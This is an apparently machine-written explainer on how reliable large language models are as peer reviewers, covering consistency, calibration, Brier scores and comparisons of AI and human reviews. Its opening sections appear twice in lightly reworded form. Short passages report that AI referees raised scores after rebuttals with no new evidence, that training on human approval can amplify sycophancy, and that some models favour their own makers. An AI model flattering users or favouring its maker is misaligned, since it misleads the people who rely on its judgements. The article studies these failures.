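# Large language models as peer reviewers: how reliable they are and how to test their stated probabilities

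## What a peer reviewer does and what reliability means

Peer review is the assessment of research by other specialists before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues write in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that science expects reviewers to check that the methods are sound and the conclusions follow from the evidence, judge whether the work is original, and catch statistical mistakes, plagiarism and fabricated data. Most journal reviewers work unpaid, and submissions have grown faster than the supply of people qualified to read them. Publishers, conferences and individual reviewers have therefore begun to use large language models for part of the work. These are programs, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, that learn from very large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. An AI reviewer is a large language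 model, alone or with tools, used to assess research. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence used one to review all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting, according to Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*.

Whether such a reviewer is reliable depends on which part of reviewing one means, and on what one compares it with.

### Four jobs in one review

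In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave its reviewers a form that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reprint. It required a summary, a written evaluation of originality, quality, clarity and significance, an overall score from 1 ("Trivial or wrong") to 10, and a confidence score from 1 to 5, where 5 meant among other things that the reviewer had checked the mathematics carefully. Filling in such a form, and deciding what to believe afterwards, takes at least four kinds of work:

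- Writing criticisms. The reviewer tells the authors what to fix, explain or add. A criticism can be useful even where the paper contains no mistake.
- Finding errors. Here a fact settles the matter: the abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5 times and the results table gives 2.25.
- Scoring the paper. All the reviewer's impressions go into one number, which means something only next to the numbers that other papers receive.
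- Judging how likely the paper's claims are to be true. The NeurIPS form has no field for this. A careful study of a doubtful effect can deserve a high score and a low probability.

Being good at one of these jobs does not make a reviewer good at the others. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, review 165 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The models were fairer than people in one respect. Qwen's mean score stayed between 7.38 and 7.44 when Alharbi attached prestigious or obscure affiliations to the same manuscripts. By contrast, Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a computer science conference where human reviewers who could see the names clearly favoured famous authors and universities. But the two models hardly separated good papers from bad. Their average scores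 lay between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of manuscripts, while human reviewers gave the clear rejects 3.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. The models also found only 12.1% of the 145 errors that Alharbi had planted.

The split can also occur within a single model. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether models recognised 40 research questions, taken from papers newly accepted at a conference on language modelling, as open. When the prompt demanded a yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied. When the prompt asked, as a researcher would, whether anyone had studied the question, the model stated plainly that nobody had in only 8% of its answers. In most of the others, it said that the question was open but then described related work as having done most of it. All six frontier systems in the test had such a gap, from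 30 to 90 percentage points, and across 22 models the more capable ones tended to judge more accurately but also to have wider gaps. This is a small test in a single-author preprint, and two AI models labelled the answers, but it gives a reason not to infer a model's verdict from the tone of its prose.

### How a model turns a paper into a review

A language model receives the paper's text and a prompt, which gives the instructions for the task. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the review is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, so two runs on the same paper can differ. The model generates the overall score the same way, writing a "7" because that numeral was probable given the preceding text.

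How well a model reviews a paper depends a great deal on the prompt, and also on the tools it can use. In Alharbi's study, adding one sentence telling the models to cross-check numbers and figures raised the share of planted errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro as agents that could open the paper's files and code, run commands and search the web, with the publisher's site blocked so that they couldn't read the published reviews. The prompt asked for at most five criticisms, each with a main claim and quoted evidence. The same model might not match its results from this setup in a plain chat window.

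### Consistency, agreement and correctness

People use "reliable" for three properties of a reviewer: consistency, which is giving the same answer on repetition; agreement, which is giving the same answer as other reviewers; and correctness, which is giving the true answer. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives an example of how much these properties can differ. Two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would reach the same decisions every time, but the decisions would be worthless.

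AI reviewers are not always consistent. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 11,513 papers three times from their abstracts, and the intraclass correlation between runs was 0.417, where 1 would mean identical scores. Averaging several runs reduced the noise but did not improve the model's accept-or-reject decisions, because averaging does not correct scores that are consistently too high or too low. With a cut-off at a score of 6, agreement with the real decisions stayed between 0.046 and 0.052 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Choosing a cut-off that rejected about the right share of papers raised kappa to 0.288 with a single run, so the scores did contain some information about which papers were better.

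Other models and tasks give more stable results. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), a study of how much a paper owes to each part of the earlier literature, a language model repeated its own annotations more closely than human annotators repeated theirs. The paper warns that a model may reproduce the same bias on every run. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found evidence of this when two models judged literature reviews. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with each other at rates above 0.7 on every quality dimension, including those on which they matched experts poorly. A shared preference for fluent, well-formatted text probably explains the agreement. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models decide more consistently than human committees and concludes that they provide a more reliable signal of paper quality. That conclusion needs evidence that the models' decisions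 are correct, which consistency cannot provide.

Asking a model the same question several times can still help identify its wrong answers. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), how often Llama 3.1 405B repeated an answer separated its right answers from its wrong ones very well, scoring 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Its stated confidence scored 0.547, barely better than chance. An answer that changes from run to run is probably a guess, but a model can also repeat the same mistake every time.

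### How well human reviewers do

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme that year, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and did not tell the reviewers about it. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the results of both:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
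| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021 the two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, but on average each turned down about half of the papers the other accepted. Both accepted 99 papers, they split on 203, and neither accepted the remaining 580, including 118 that were withdrawn. The overall disagreement rate is lower because the committees agreed to reject most papers. Among the papers that at least one committee accepted, splits outnumbered joint acceptances by about two to one.

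Only some of this disagreement is error. The 2021 chairs later took some of the papers on which the two committees had disagreed and showed their senior reviewers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the senior reviewers said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement, and in 45% they stood by their own decision. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed.

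Human reviewers miss many weaknesses. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recount a 1998 experiment in medical publishing in which reviewers found on average two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. They also cite an average kappa of about 0.17 between reviewers of journal manuscripts. Two in eight is about twice the rate at which Alharbi's models found planted errors under the ordinary prompt, but the comparison is loose because the papers and errors were very different.

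All this limits what agreement with human reviewers can prove. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the quality that all of a paper's reviewers perceived, the individual reviewer's habitual generosity, and their private opinion of the paper. After they removed generosity, shared quality and private opinion contributed almost equally to the variance (1.28 and 1.27). A reviewer who knew the shared quality perfectly would therefore correlate with one person's adjusted score at only √(1.28/2.55), or about 0.71. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) argues similarly that for grants, where reviewers agree even less, a modest correlation between a model and an expert may be close to the best achievable.

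The shared part of human opinion may not reflect merit very well either. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation (0.05) between the scores of 414 accepted papers and their citation counts, though they did find one for rejected papers. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. I would not rely too much on this result, because citations are a crude measure and the accepted papers all scored well, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

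## What a peer reviewer does and what reliability means

Peer review is the assessment of research by other specialists before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. According to Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, reviewers should check that the methods are sound and that the conclusions follow from the evidence, judge whether the work is original, and catch statistical mistakes, plagiarism and fabricated data. Most journal reviewers work unpaid, and submissions have grown faster than the supply of people qualified to read them. Publishers, conferences and individual reviewers have therefore begun to use large language models for part of the work. These are programs, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. An AI reviewer is a large language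 model, with or without tools, that someone asks to assess research. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence ran one on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting, according to Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*.

Whether such a reviewer is reliable depends on which part of reviewing one means, and on what one compares it with.

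### Four jobs in one review

In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave its reviewers a form that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reprint. It required a summary, a written evaluation of originality, quality, clarity and significance, an overall score from 1 ("Trivial or wrong") to 10, and a confidence score from 1 to 5, where 5 meant among other things that the reviewer had checked the mathematics carefully. Filling in such a form, and deciding what to believe afterwards, takes at least four kinds of work:

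- Writing criticisms. The reviewer tells the authors what to fix, explain or add. A criticism can be useful even where the paper contains no mistake.
- Finding errors. Here a fact settles the matter: the abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5 times and the results table gives 2.25.
- Scoring the paper. All the reviewer's impressions go into one number, which means something only next to the numbers that other papers receive.
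- Judging how likely the paper's claims are to be true. The NeurIPS form has no field for this. A careful study of a doubtful effect can deserve a high score and a low probability.

Being good at one of these jobs does not make a reviewer good at the others. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, review 165 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The models were fairer than people in one respect. When Alharbi attached prestigious or obscure affiliations to the same manuscripts, Qwen's mean score stayed between 7.38 and 7.44. By contrast, Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a computer science conference at which human reviewers who could see the names clearly favoured famous authors and universities. But the two models hardly separated good papers from bad. Their average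 scores lay between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of manuscripts, while human reviewers gave the clear rejects 3.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. The models also found only 12.1% of the 145 errors Alharbi had planted.

A single model can also judge a question correctly when asked for a yes or no, yet obscure that judgement in a longer answer. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether models recognised 40 research questions as open, using questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language modelling. When the prompt demanded a yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied. When the prompt asked, as a researcher would, whether anyone had studied the question, only 8% of its answers stated plainly that nobody had. Most of the others acknowledged that the question was open but then described related work as having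 done most of it. All six frontier systems in the test had a gap of this kind, from 30 to 90 percentage points, and across 22 models the more capable ones tended to have both more accurate judgements and wider gaps. This is a small test in a preprint by one author, and two AI models labelled the answers, but it gives a reason not to infer a model's verdict from the tone of its prose.

### How a model turns a paper into a review

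A language model receives the text of the paper and a prompt containing the instructions. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the review is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, which is why two runs on the same paper can differ. The model generates the overall score the same way. It writes a "7" because that numeral was probable given the preceding text.

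The prompt matters a great deal. In Alharbi's study, adding one sentence that told the models to cross-check numbers and figures raised the share of planted errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%. Tools matter too. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro as agents, which could open the paper's files and code, run commands and search the web. They blocked the publisher's site so that the models couldn't read the published reviews. The prompt asked for at most five criticisms, each with a main claim and quoted evidence. Results from a setup like this depend on the model, the prompt and the tools together, so the same model in a plain chat window may not match them.

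### Consistency, agreement and correctness

People use "reliable" for three properties of a reviewer: consistency (giving the same answer when asked again), agreement (giving the same answer as other reviewers), and correctness (giving the true answer). In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) give an example of consistency and agreement without correctness. Two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would reach the same decisions every time, but those decisions would be worthless.

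AI reviewers do not always give the same paper the same score. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 11,513 papers three times from their abstracts, and the intraclass correlation between runs was 0.417, where 1 would mean identical scores. Averaging several runs reduced the noise but did not improve the model's poor accept-or-reject decisions. With a cut-off at a score of 6, their agreement with the real decisions stayed between 0.046 and 0.052 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging does not correct scores that are consistently too high or too low for the cut-off. Choosing a cut-off that rejected about the right share of papers gave a kappa of 0.288 with a single run, so the scores did contain some information about which papers were better.

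Other models and tasks give more stable results. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), a study of how much a paper owes to earlier work, a language model repeated its own annotations more closely than human annotators repeated theirs. The paper warns, however, that a model may reproduce the same bias on every run. Different models may also share a bias. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged literature reviews and agreed with each other at rates above 0.7 on every quality dimension, even where they agreed poorly with experts, probably because both favor fluent, well-formatted text. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models decide more consistently than human committees, and concludes that they provide a more reliable signal of paper quality. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, so that conclusion would need evidence that the decisions are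 correct.

Repeating a question can still help identify wrong answers. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), the consistency of Llama 3.1 405B's answers distinguished right ones from wrong ones very well (0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), while its self-reported confidence did barely better than chance (0.547). An answer that changes from run to run is probably a guess, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

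### How well human reviewers do

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme that year, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and did not tell the reviewers about it. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the results of both:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
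| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021 both committees accepted 99 papers, neither accepted 580 (including 118 withdrawn papers), and they split on 203. They disagreed on 23% of all the papers, but a paper accepted by one committee had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other. The overall disagreement rate looks low because it includes the many papers that neither committee accepted. Among the papers that at least one committee accepted, splits outnumber joint acceptances by about two to one.

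Not all of this inconsistency is error. The 2021 chairs later showed the senior reviewers of split papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the senior reviewers said that the paper was borderline and that the committees didn't really disagree. In 45%, they stood by their own decision. But in some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed.

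Human reviewers miss a lot. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recount a 1998 experiment in medical publishing in which reviewers found on average two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. They also cite low agreement between reviewers of journal manuscripts, with an average kappa of about 0.17. Two in eight is about twice the rate of Alharbi's models under the ordinary prompt, but the comparison is loose because the papers and planted errors were very different.

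All this limits what a model's agreement with human reviewers can prove. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the quality that all reviewers of a paper perceived, the individual reviewer's habitual generosity, and that reviewer's private opinion of the paper. After they removed generosity, shared quality and private opinion contributed almost equally to the variance (1.28 and 1.27). A reviewer who knew the shared quality perfectly would therefore correlate with one person's score at only √(1.28/2.55), or about 0.71. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) similarly argues that low agreement among experts on grants limits how closely any model can agree with them, so a modest correlation need not mean the model is bad.

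The shared part of human reviewers' opinions may not track merit very well either. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores of 414 accepted papers with how often other researchers had cited them, and found a correlation of 0.05, which was not significant. Scores did correlate with citations for rejected papers. They conclude that the process identified poor papers well but good papers badly. This calls for some caution because citations are a crude measure of merit, and accepted papers mostly had high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

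Human scores also change. In *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026), 29.7% of reviews had a different overall score after the authors' reply. The model that best predicted the score from the review text was Qwen3.5-27B for the earlier scores and Qwen3.5-9B for the later ones. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) does not treat a mismatch with the human score as "an objectively incorrect judgement".

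Some of a reviewer's tasks can be checked against something better than human judgment. Researchers who plant an error in a paper know that it is there, and a forecast can eventually be compared with the outcome. Scores and criticisms have no known correct answer, so studies of them rely on human judgment.

### Calibration, the Brier score and log-odds

A stated probability is the number a model gives when asked how likely a claim is to be true. A single stated probability can almost never be judged right or wrong, since a reviewer who gives 70% expects to be mistaken three times in ten, so the test has to cover many claims. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out to be true. If a reviewer is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true. People fail this test too. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that researchers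 who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021 gave their own papers a median chance of acceptance of about 70%, when the actual rate was 25.8%.

The Brier score is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For a stated 70%, the squared difference is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the claim is true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and somebody who answers 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25.

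Suppose, to simplify, that every NeurIPS author had said 70%. Their average squared error would have been 0.258 × 0.09 + 0.742 × 0.49, or about 0.39, which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% throughout. If they had all said 25.8%, the acceptance rate, it would have been about 0.19. The difference is the square of the gap between 0.70 and 0.258, and it measures their poor calibration. The remaining 0.19 is there because saying 25.8% about every paper, though perfectly calibrated, doesn't help tell which papers will get in. To score lower than that, a forecaster has to give high probabilities to the papers that succeed and low ones to those that fail.

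Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)), are a scale for measuring shifts in a probability p. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. Probabilities below 50% have negative log-odds, such as −2.20 for 10%. Going from 50% to 60% is a shift of 0.41, while going from 89% to 99% is a shift of 2.50. Both are ten percentage points, but the second shift cuts the chance that the claim is false from 11% to 1%. A bias that adds 1 to the log-odds takes 50% to 73% but 90% only to 96%, so the same bias can look large in percentage points on one question and negligible on another.

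### Acquiescence, sycophancy and partiality

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with whatever statement one is given. A model shows it if it gives 65% to "this effect will replicate" and 60% to "this effect will not replicate", because the two numbers should add up to 100%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews literature that puts the effect at around 10% in surveys of people. Its own English-language tests of five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, instead found a bias towards answering "no", in four of the five even when "no" meant agreement. Because the tests used only older models and legal texts, the direction may well differ for newer models and scientific claims. Detecting the bias requires testing both wordings.

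Sycophancy is a tendency to give the answer that the user seems to want. *When AI reviews science* (2026) tested an AI referee for this by answering its criticisms with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. The referee then raised its score for 81% of the papers and lowered it for none. Human reviewers also change scores after rebuttals, but those rebuttals usually contain arguments or data.

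Training on human approval can make a model more sycophantic. Developers commonly finish a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers then adjust the language model towards answers with a high predicted preference, or reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. If endorsing the user's mistake always earns one point more than correcting it, and β is 1, training adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of endorsement. A model that endorsed the mistake in 30% of its answers would then do so in 54%, and a model that did so in 1% would do so in 2.7%. The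 probability changes most when the model was undecided to begin with, as it often is about the merit of a paper. If the raters prefer corrections, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

Partiality is a tendency to judge claims about one group more kindly or more harshly than the same claims about another. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own maker than on the others, while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such difference. Such a bias may be unintended. *Value Leakage* (2026) finds an own-company bias in Claude models and says Anthropic probably did not want it. Models can also be partial based on who makes a claim. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language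 Models* (2025), models agreed less with statements about COVID-19 policy when the prompt attributed them to a Chinese source.

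## Comparing AI criticisms with those of experts

No paper comes with a full list of valid criticisms, so somebody has to judge the criticisms an AI reviewer writes. The AI reviewer's rating depends a good deal on who the judges are, what they can see and which qualities they rate. The main comparisons of 2026 made these choices differently, which probably explains some of their disagreement.

### How to set up a fair comparison

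The AI and human reviewers should read the same manuscripts, because weak papers offer more to criticise than strong ones. They should also read the same version, because authors revise after review and the published article may no longer contain the faults that the human reviewers found. Kim and colleagues therefore chose papers whose submitted version was on a preprint server and whose first-round reviews the journal had released.

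Judges shouldn't know which reviews came from a model, because their opinion of AI may affect their scores. Models tend to write in recognisable headings and numbered lists, so removing the names is not enough. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, a study of a cardiology journal, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) had two investigators rewrite all 118 reviews in one plain format before two editors scored them. The investigators knew where each review came from, so their rewriting could have favoured one side.

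Judges also need to know the field and have the manuscript in front of them. A fluent, specific criticism can be wrong about what specialists consider normal practice. It can also describe something as missing when the manuscript includes it, and nobody can detect that error from the review alone.

Judges should rate correctness, importance and evidence separately. Otherwise, a well-documented criticism may get a high mark even though its main point is wrong. Kim and colleagues split every review into single criticisms and had experts rate each one in three steps. The expert first decided whether the main point was correct and clearly stated, and had to answer no if they had even slight doubt. A criticism that passed then got 2 points for importance if acting on it would improve the paper, 1 if it was minor but worth keeping (such as pointing out a typo), and 0 if the reviewer should have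 left it out. If it got at least 1 point, the expert then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

### What 45 scientists thought of the reviews

Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists from 25 institutions, about half of them faculty members. They spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences and came from *Nature* and its sister journals, including 73 from *Nature Communications*. After rating a paper's criticisms, each scientist also named its best and worst human reviewers. The results below are averages over papers, and the last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, scored 2 points for importance and had enough evidence.

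| Reviewer | Correct | Importance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer (p = 0.009), while the leads of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.23 and 0.65). All three clearly beat the worst human reviewer.

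Some of the models' advantage probably comes from the prompt, which limited them to five criticisms and told them to include only significant issues. The human reviewers had no such limit, and wrote 8.8 criticisms on average and 72 in one case. The limit seems more likely to raise the models' percentage of good criticisms than to lower it, since a reviewer who may make only five points will drop the weak ones, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for the models. The best human reviewers were ahead in raw counts, with 544 ratings of their criticisms passing all three steps, against 259 for GPT-5.2. The best human review therefore gave an author about twice as many good criticisms as GPT-5.2's review did, along with more poor ones. This may be why the scientists rated the models less favorably when they compared whole reviews. They thought that GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded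 the best human reviewer in 48.6% of their assessments, and that each of the other two models did so in only about 30%.

The scientists also knew which reviews came from models, because the rating sheet labelled them as AI reviewers. Even without the labels, the fixed format of claim, quotation and comment would have revealed this. It is hard to say which way this knowledge biased the ratings. The format probably raised the evidence scores, because the prompt required quotations with several sentences of comment on each, which human reviewers rarely supply.

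For 27 papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, on evidence 88.0% and on importance only 59.9%. The agreement on correctness is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because both scientists rated most criticisms correct and so would usually agree even by chance. The published counts imply that 165 of the 908 criticisms were rated incorrect by at least one scientist, but only 36 by both.

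Both scientists rejected those 36 criticisms, which included 25 of the 340 from the models (7.4%) but only 11 of the 568 from humans (1.9%). Disagreement between experts is therefore unlikely to fully explain the models' lower correctness. If anything, the averages in the table understate how much more often the models made a clear mistake, at least on these papers.

### Sixteen recurring weaknesses

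The scientists could also comment freely, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments on the models' failings into 16 kinds. Five of these made up almost three quarters of the total:

- ignoring what is normal in the field (54 comments)
- harsh, unrealistic or out-of-scope demands (46)
- claiming that something is missing when the paper contains it (37)
- repetition among the three AI reviewers (28)
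- vague or wordy criticism that doesn't tell the authors what to do (24)

GPT-5.2's review of a particle physics paper from CERN shows how the most common failing arises. It criticized the paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because the collaboration keeps such material internally and nobody expects authors to publish it. The criticism was reasonable by general standards of open science, but it did not account for this field's different practices.

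A more basic error is to claim that a paper omits something it contains. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on future air quality in China for ignoring its climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution in heavily polluted regions. The bias is real, but the authors had corrected for it with a calibration procedure that had its own equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the way the agents handle long material. When the files and search results together exceed what an agent can hold, it replaces the earlier parts with a summary. A detail left out of the summary then looks like an omission by the authors.

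Another 132 comments praised the models, most often for their scrutiny of statistics and methods (45), for reading the submitted code (28), for technical depth (27) and for spotting inconsistencies between sections (15). In a paper on computing quantum wavefunctions with neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the algorithm and the code, and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the calculation the authors had run. No other reviewer had made this comparison. The expert was impressed and admitted to not doing it regularly because it takes so much time.

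### PeerReview Bench

Nobody will spend 469 hours of expert time on every new model. Kim and colleagues therefore built PeerReview Bench, a benchmark of 78 papers on which an AI judge applies the same three ratings. Precision is the share of a model's criticisms that pass all three. Recall is the share of the good human criticisms, meaning those that two raters had passed on everything, that the model also makes. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. These are seven of the twelve models in the benchmark, each allowed at most five criticisms:

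| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6 |

The newer versions did no better than the older ones, and Gemini's F1 fell by half. But these scores depend on how many criticisms a model is allowed to make. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 up to fifteen, it wrote about seven on average. Its recall rose to 42.3% and its F1 to 58.6, with no loss of precision. Recall is also low partly because of how it is measured, since a second human reviewer repeats only about a quarter of what the first one says.

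The precision column may be unreliable. On the criticisms that two scientists had rated, the AI judges agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other (Claude Opus 4.7, for example, in 87.9% of cases on correctness). But the benchmark gives GPT-5.2 a precision of 88.9%, while the scientists had passed 60.0% of its criticisms. The figures are 75.5% and 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53.4% and 50.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The comparison isn't exact, because the benchmark used slightly fewer papers and a later version of the agent software, but gaps of 29 points for one model and 3 for another suggest that the AI judge passes too many criticisms, and far more so for some models. Kim and colleagues list leniency towards technically detailed criticisms among its failings. An AI judge can agree with experts on most single criticisms and still get the averages badly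 wrong if its mistakes mostly go in one direction.

### Claude Opus 4.8 against well-paid reviewers

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report a far more one-sided result and rely much more on an AI judge. Their institute at Harvard runs rapidPeer, a service that reviews university faculty's drafts before journal submission. It chooses expert reviewers, pays them well and asks for comprehensive, constructive advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. The study covers all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews.

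Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions. In the first, it had the anonymised manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, but no tools. In the second, it had a prompt written for the task and web search, which it used about twelve times per review. GPT-5.5 listed the topics relevant to each paper before seeing the reviews, so a paper with no figures, for example, got no rating for figures. It then compared the AI and human reviews without knowing which was which, and could not adapt the list to either one. Three former editors of leading journals also ranked ten randomly selected pairs.

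Times Higher Education reports that GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 100% of the pairs and the editors chose it in 87%. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas, including methods, theory, sources and figures. According to King and Worthington, the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and had about a third of the human reviews' rate of incorrect claims. They had hoped for a different result. King told Times Higher Education that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer will now have to change what it does.

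The editors read only ten pairs of reviews. Their 87% matches 26 out of 30 judgements, if each of the three editors read all ten pairs, but thirty judgements of ten pairs carry less information than thirty pairs would. Even if the editors had chosen the AI review every time, a 95% confidence interval for how often they would choose it across all such papers would start at about 69%. This is good evidence that editors usually prefer Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of papers like these, but ten pairs are too few to show precisely how often they do, or for which kinds of paper.

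The more detailed comparisons depend mostly on GPT-5.5 as the judge. Using a judge from another company prevents a model from favouring its own text, but models may also prefer AI-written text in general, as King and Worthington acknowledge. A judge that always picks the AI review also can't help find the papers on which the human reviewer did better, and the editors apparently thought there were some.

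Musgrave, a political scientist, criticised King and Worthington's paper in his newsletter after having Claude Opus 5.5 review it. He thinks they generalise much too far from a small and particular sample. He argues that the judges could only compare form because they ranked the reviews without seeing the papers, and that there was no placebo test to separate a preference for AI style from a preference for better content. He also objects to the rubric because he thinks a good referee picks out the few points that matter rather than trying to cover everything. He found Claude's report useful, but not a substitute for human judgement.

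King and Worthington do not appear to have replied publicly, but their paper describes something close to the missing placebo test. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether style explained the preference, and they checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. Musgrave may have read an earlier draft, but he is right that the overall ranking used the reviews alone. His point about the rubric also has some merit. RapidPeer had asked its human reviewers to be comprehensive too, which was fair, but a model that covers the last page as thoroughly as the first has an obvious advantage at that task. The result is about advice to authors on a draft and may not apply to advising an editor whether to publish.

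### Why a preferred review can still be wrong

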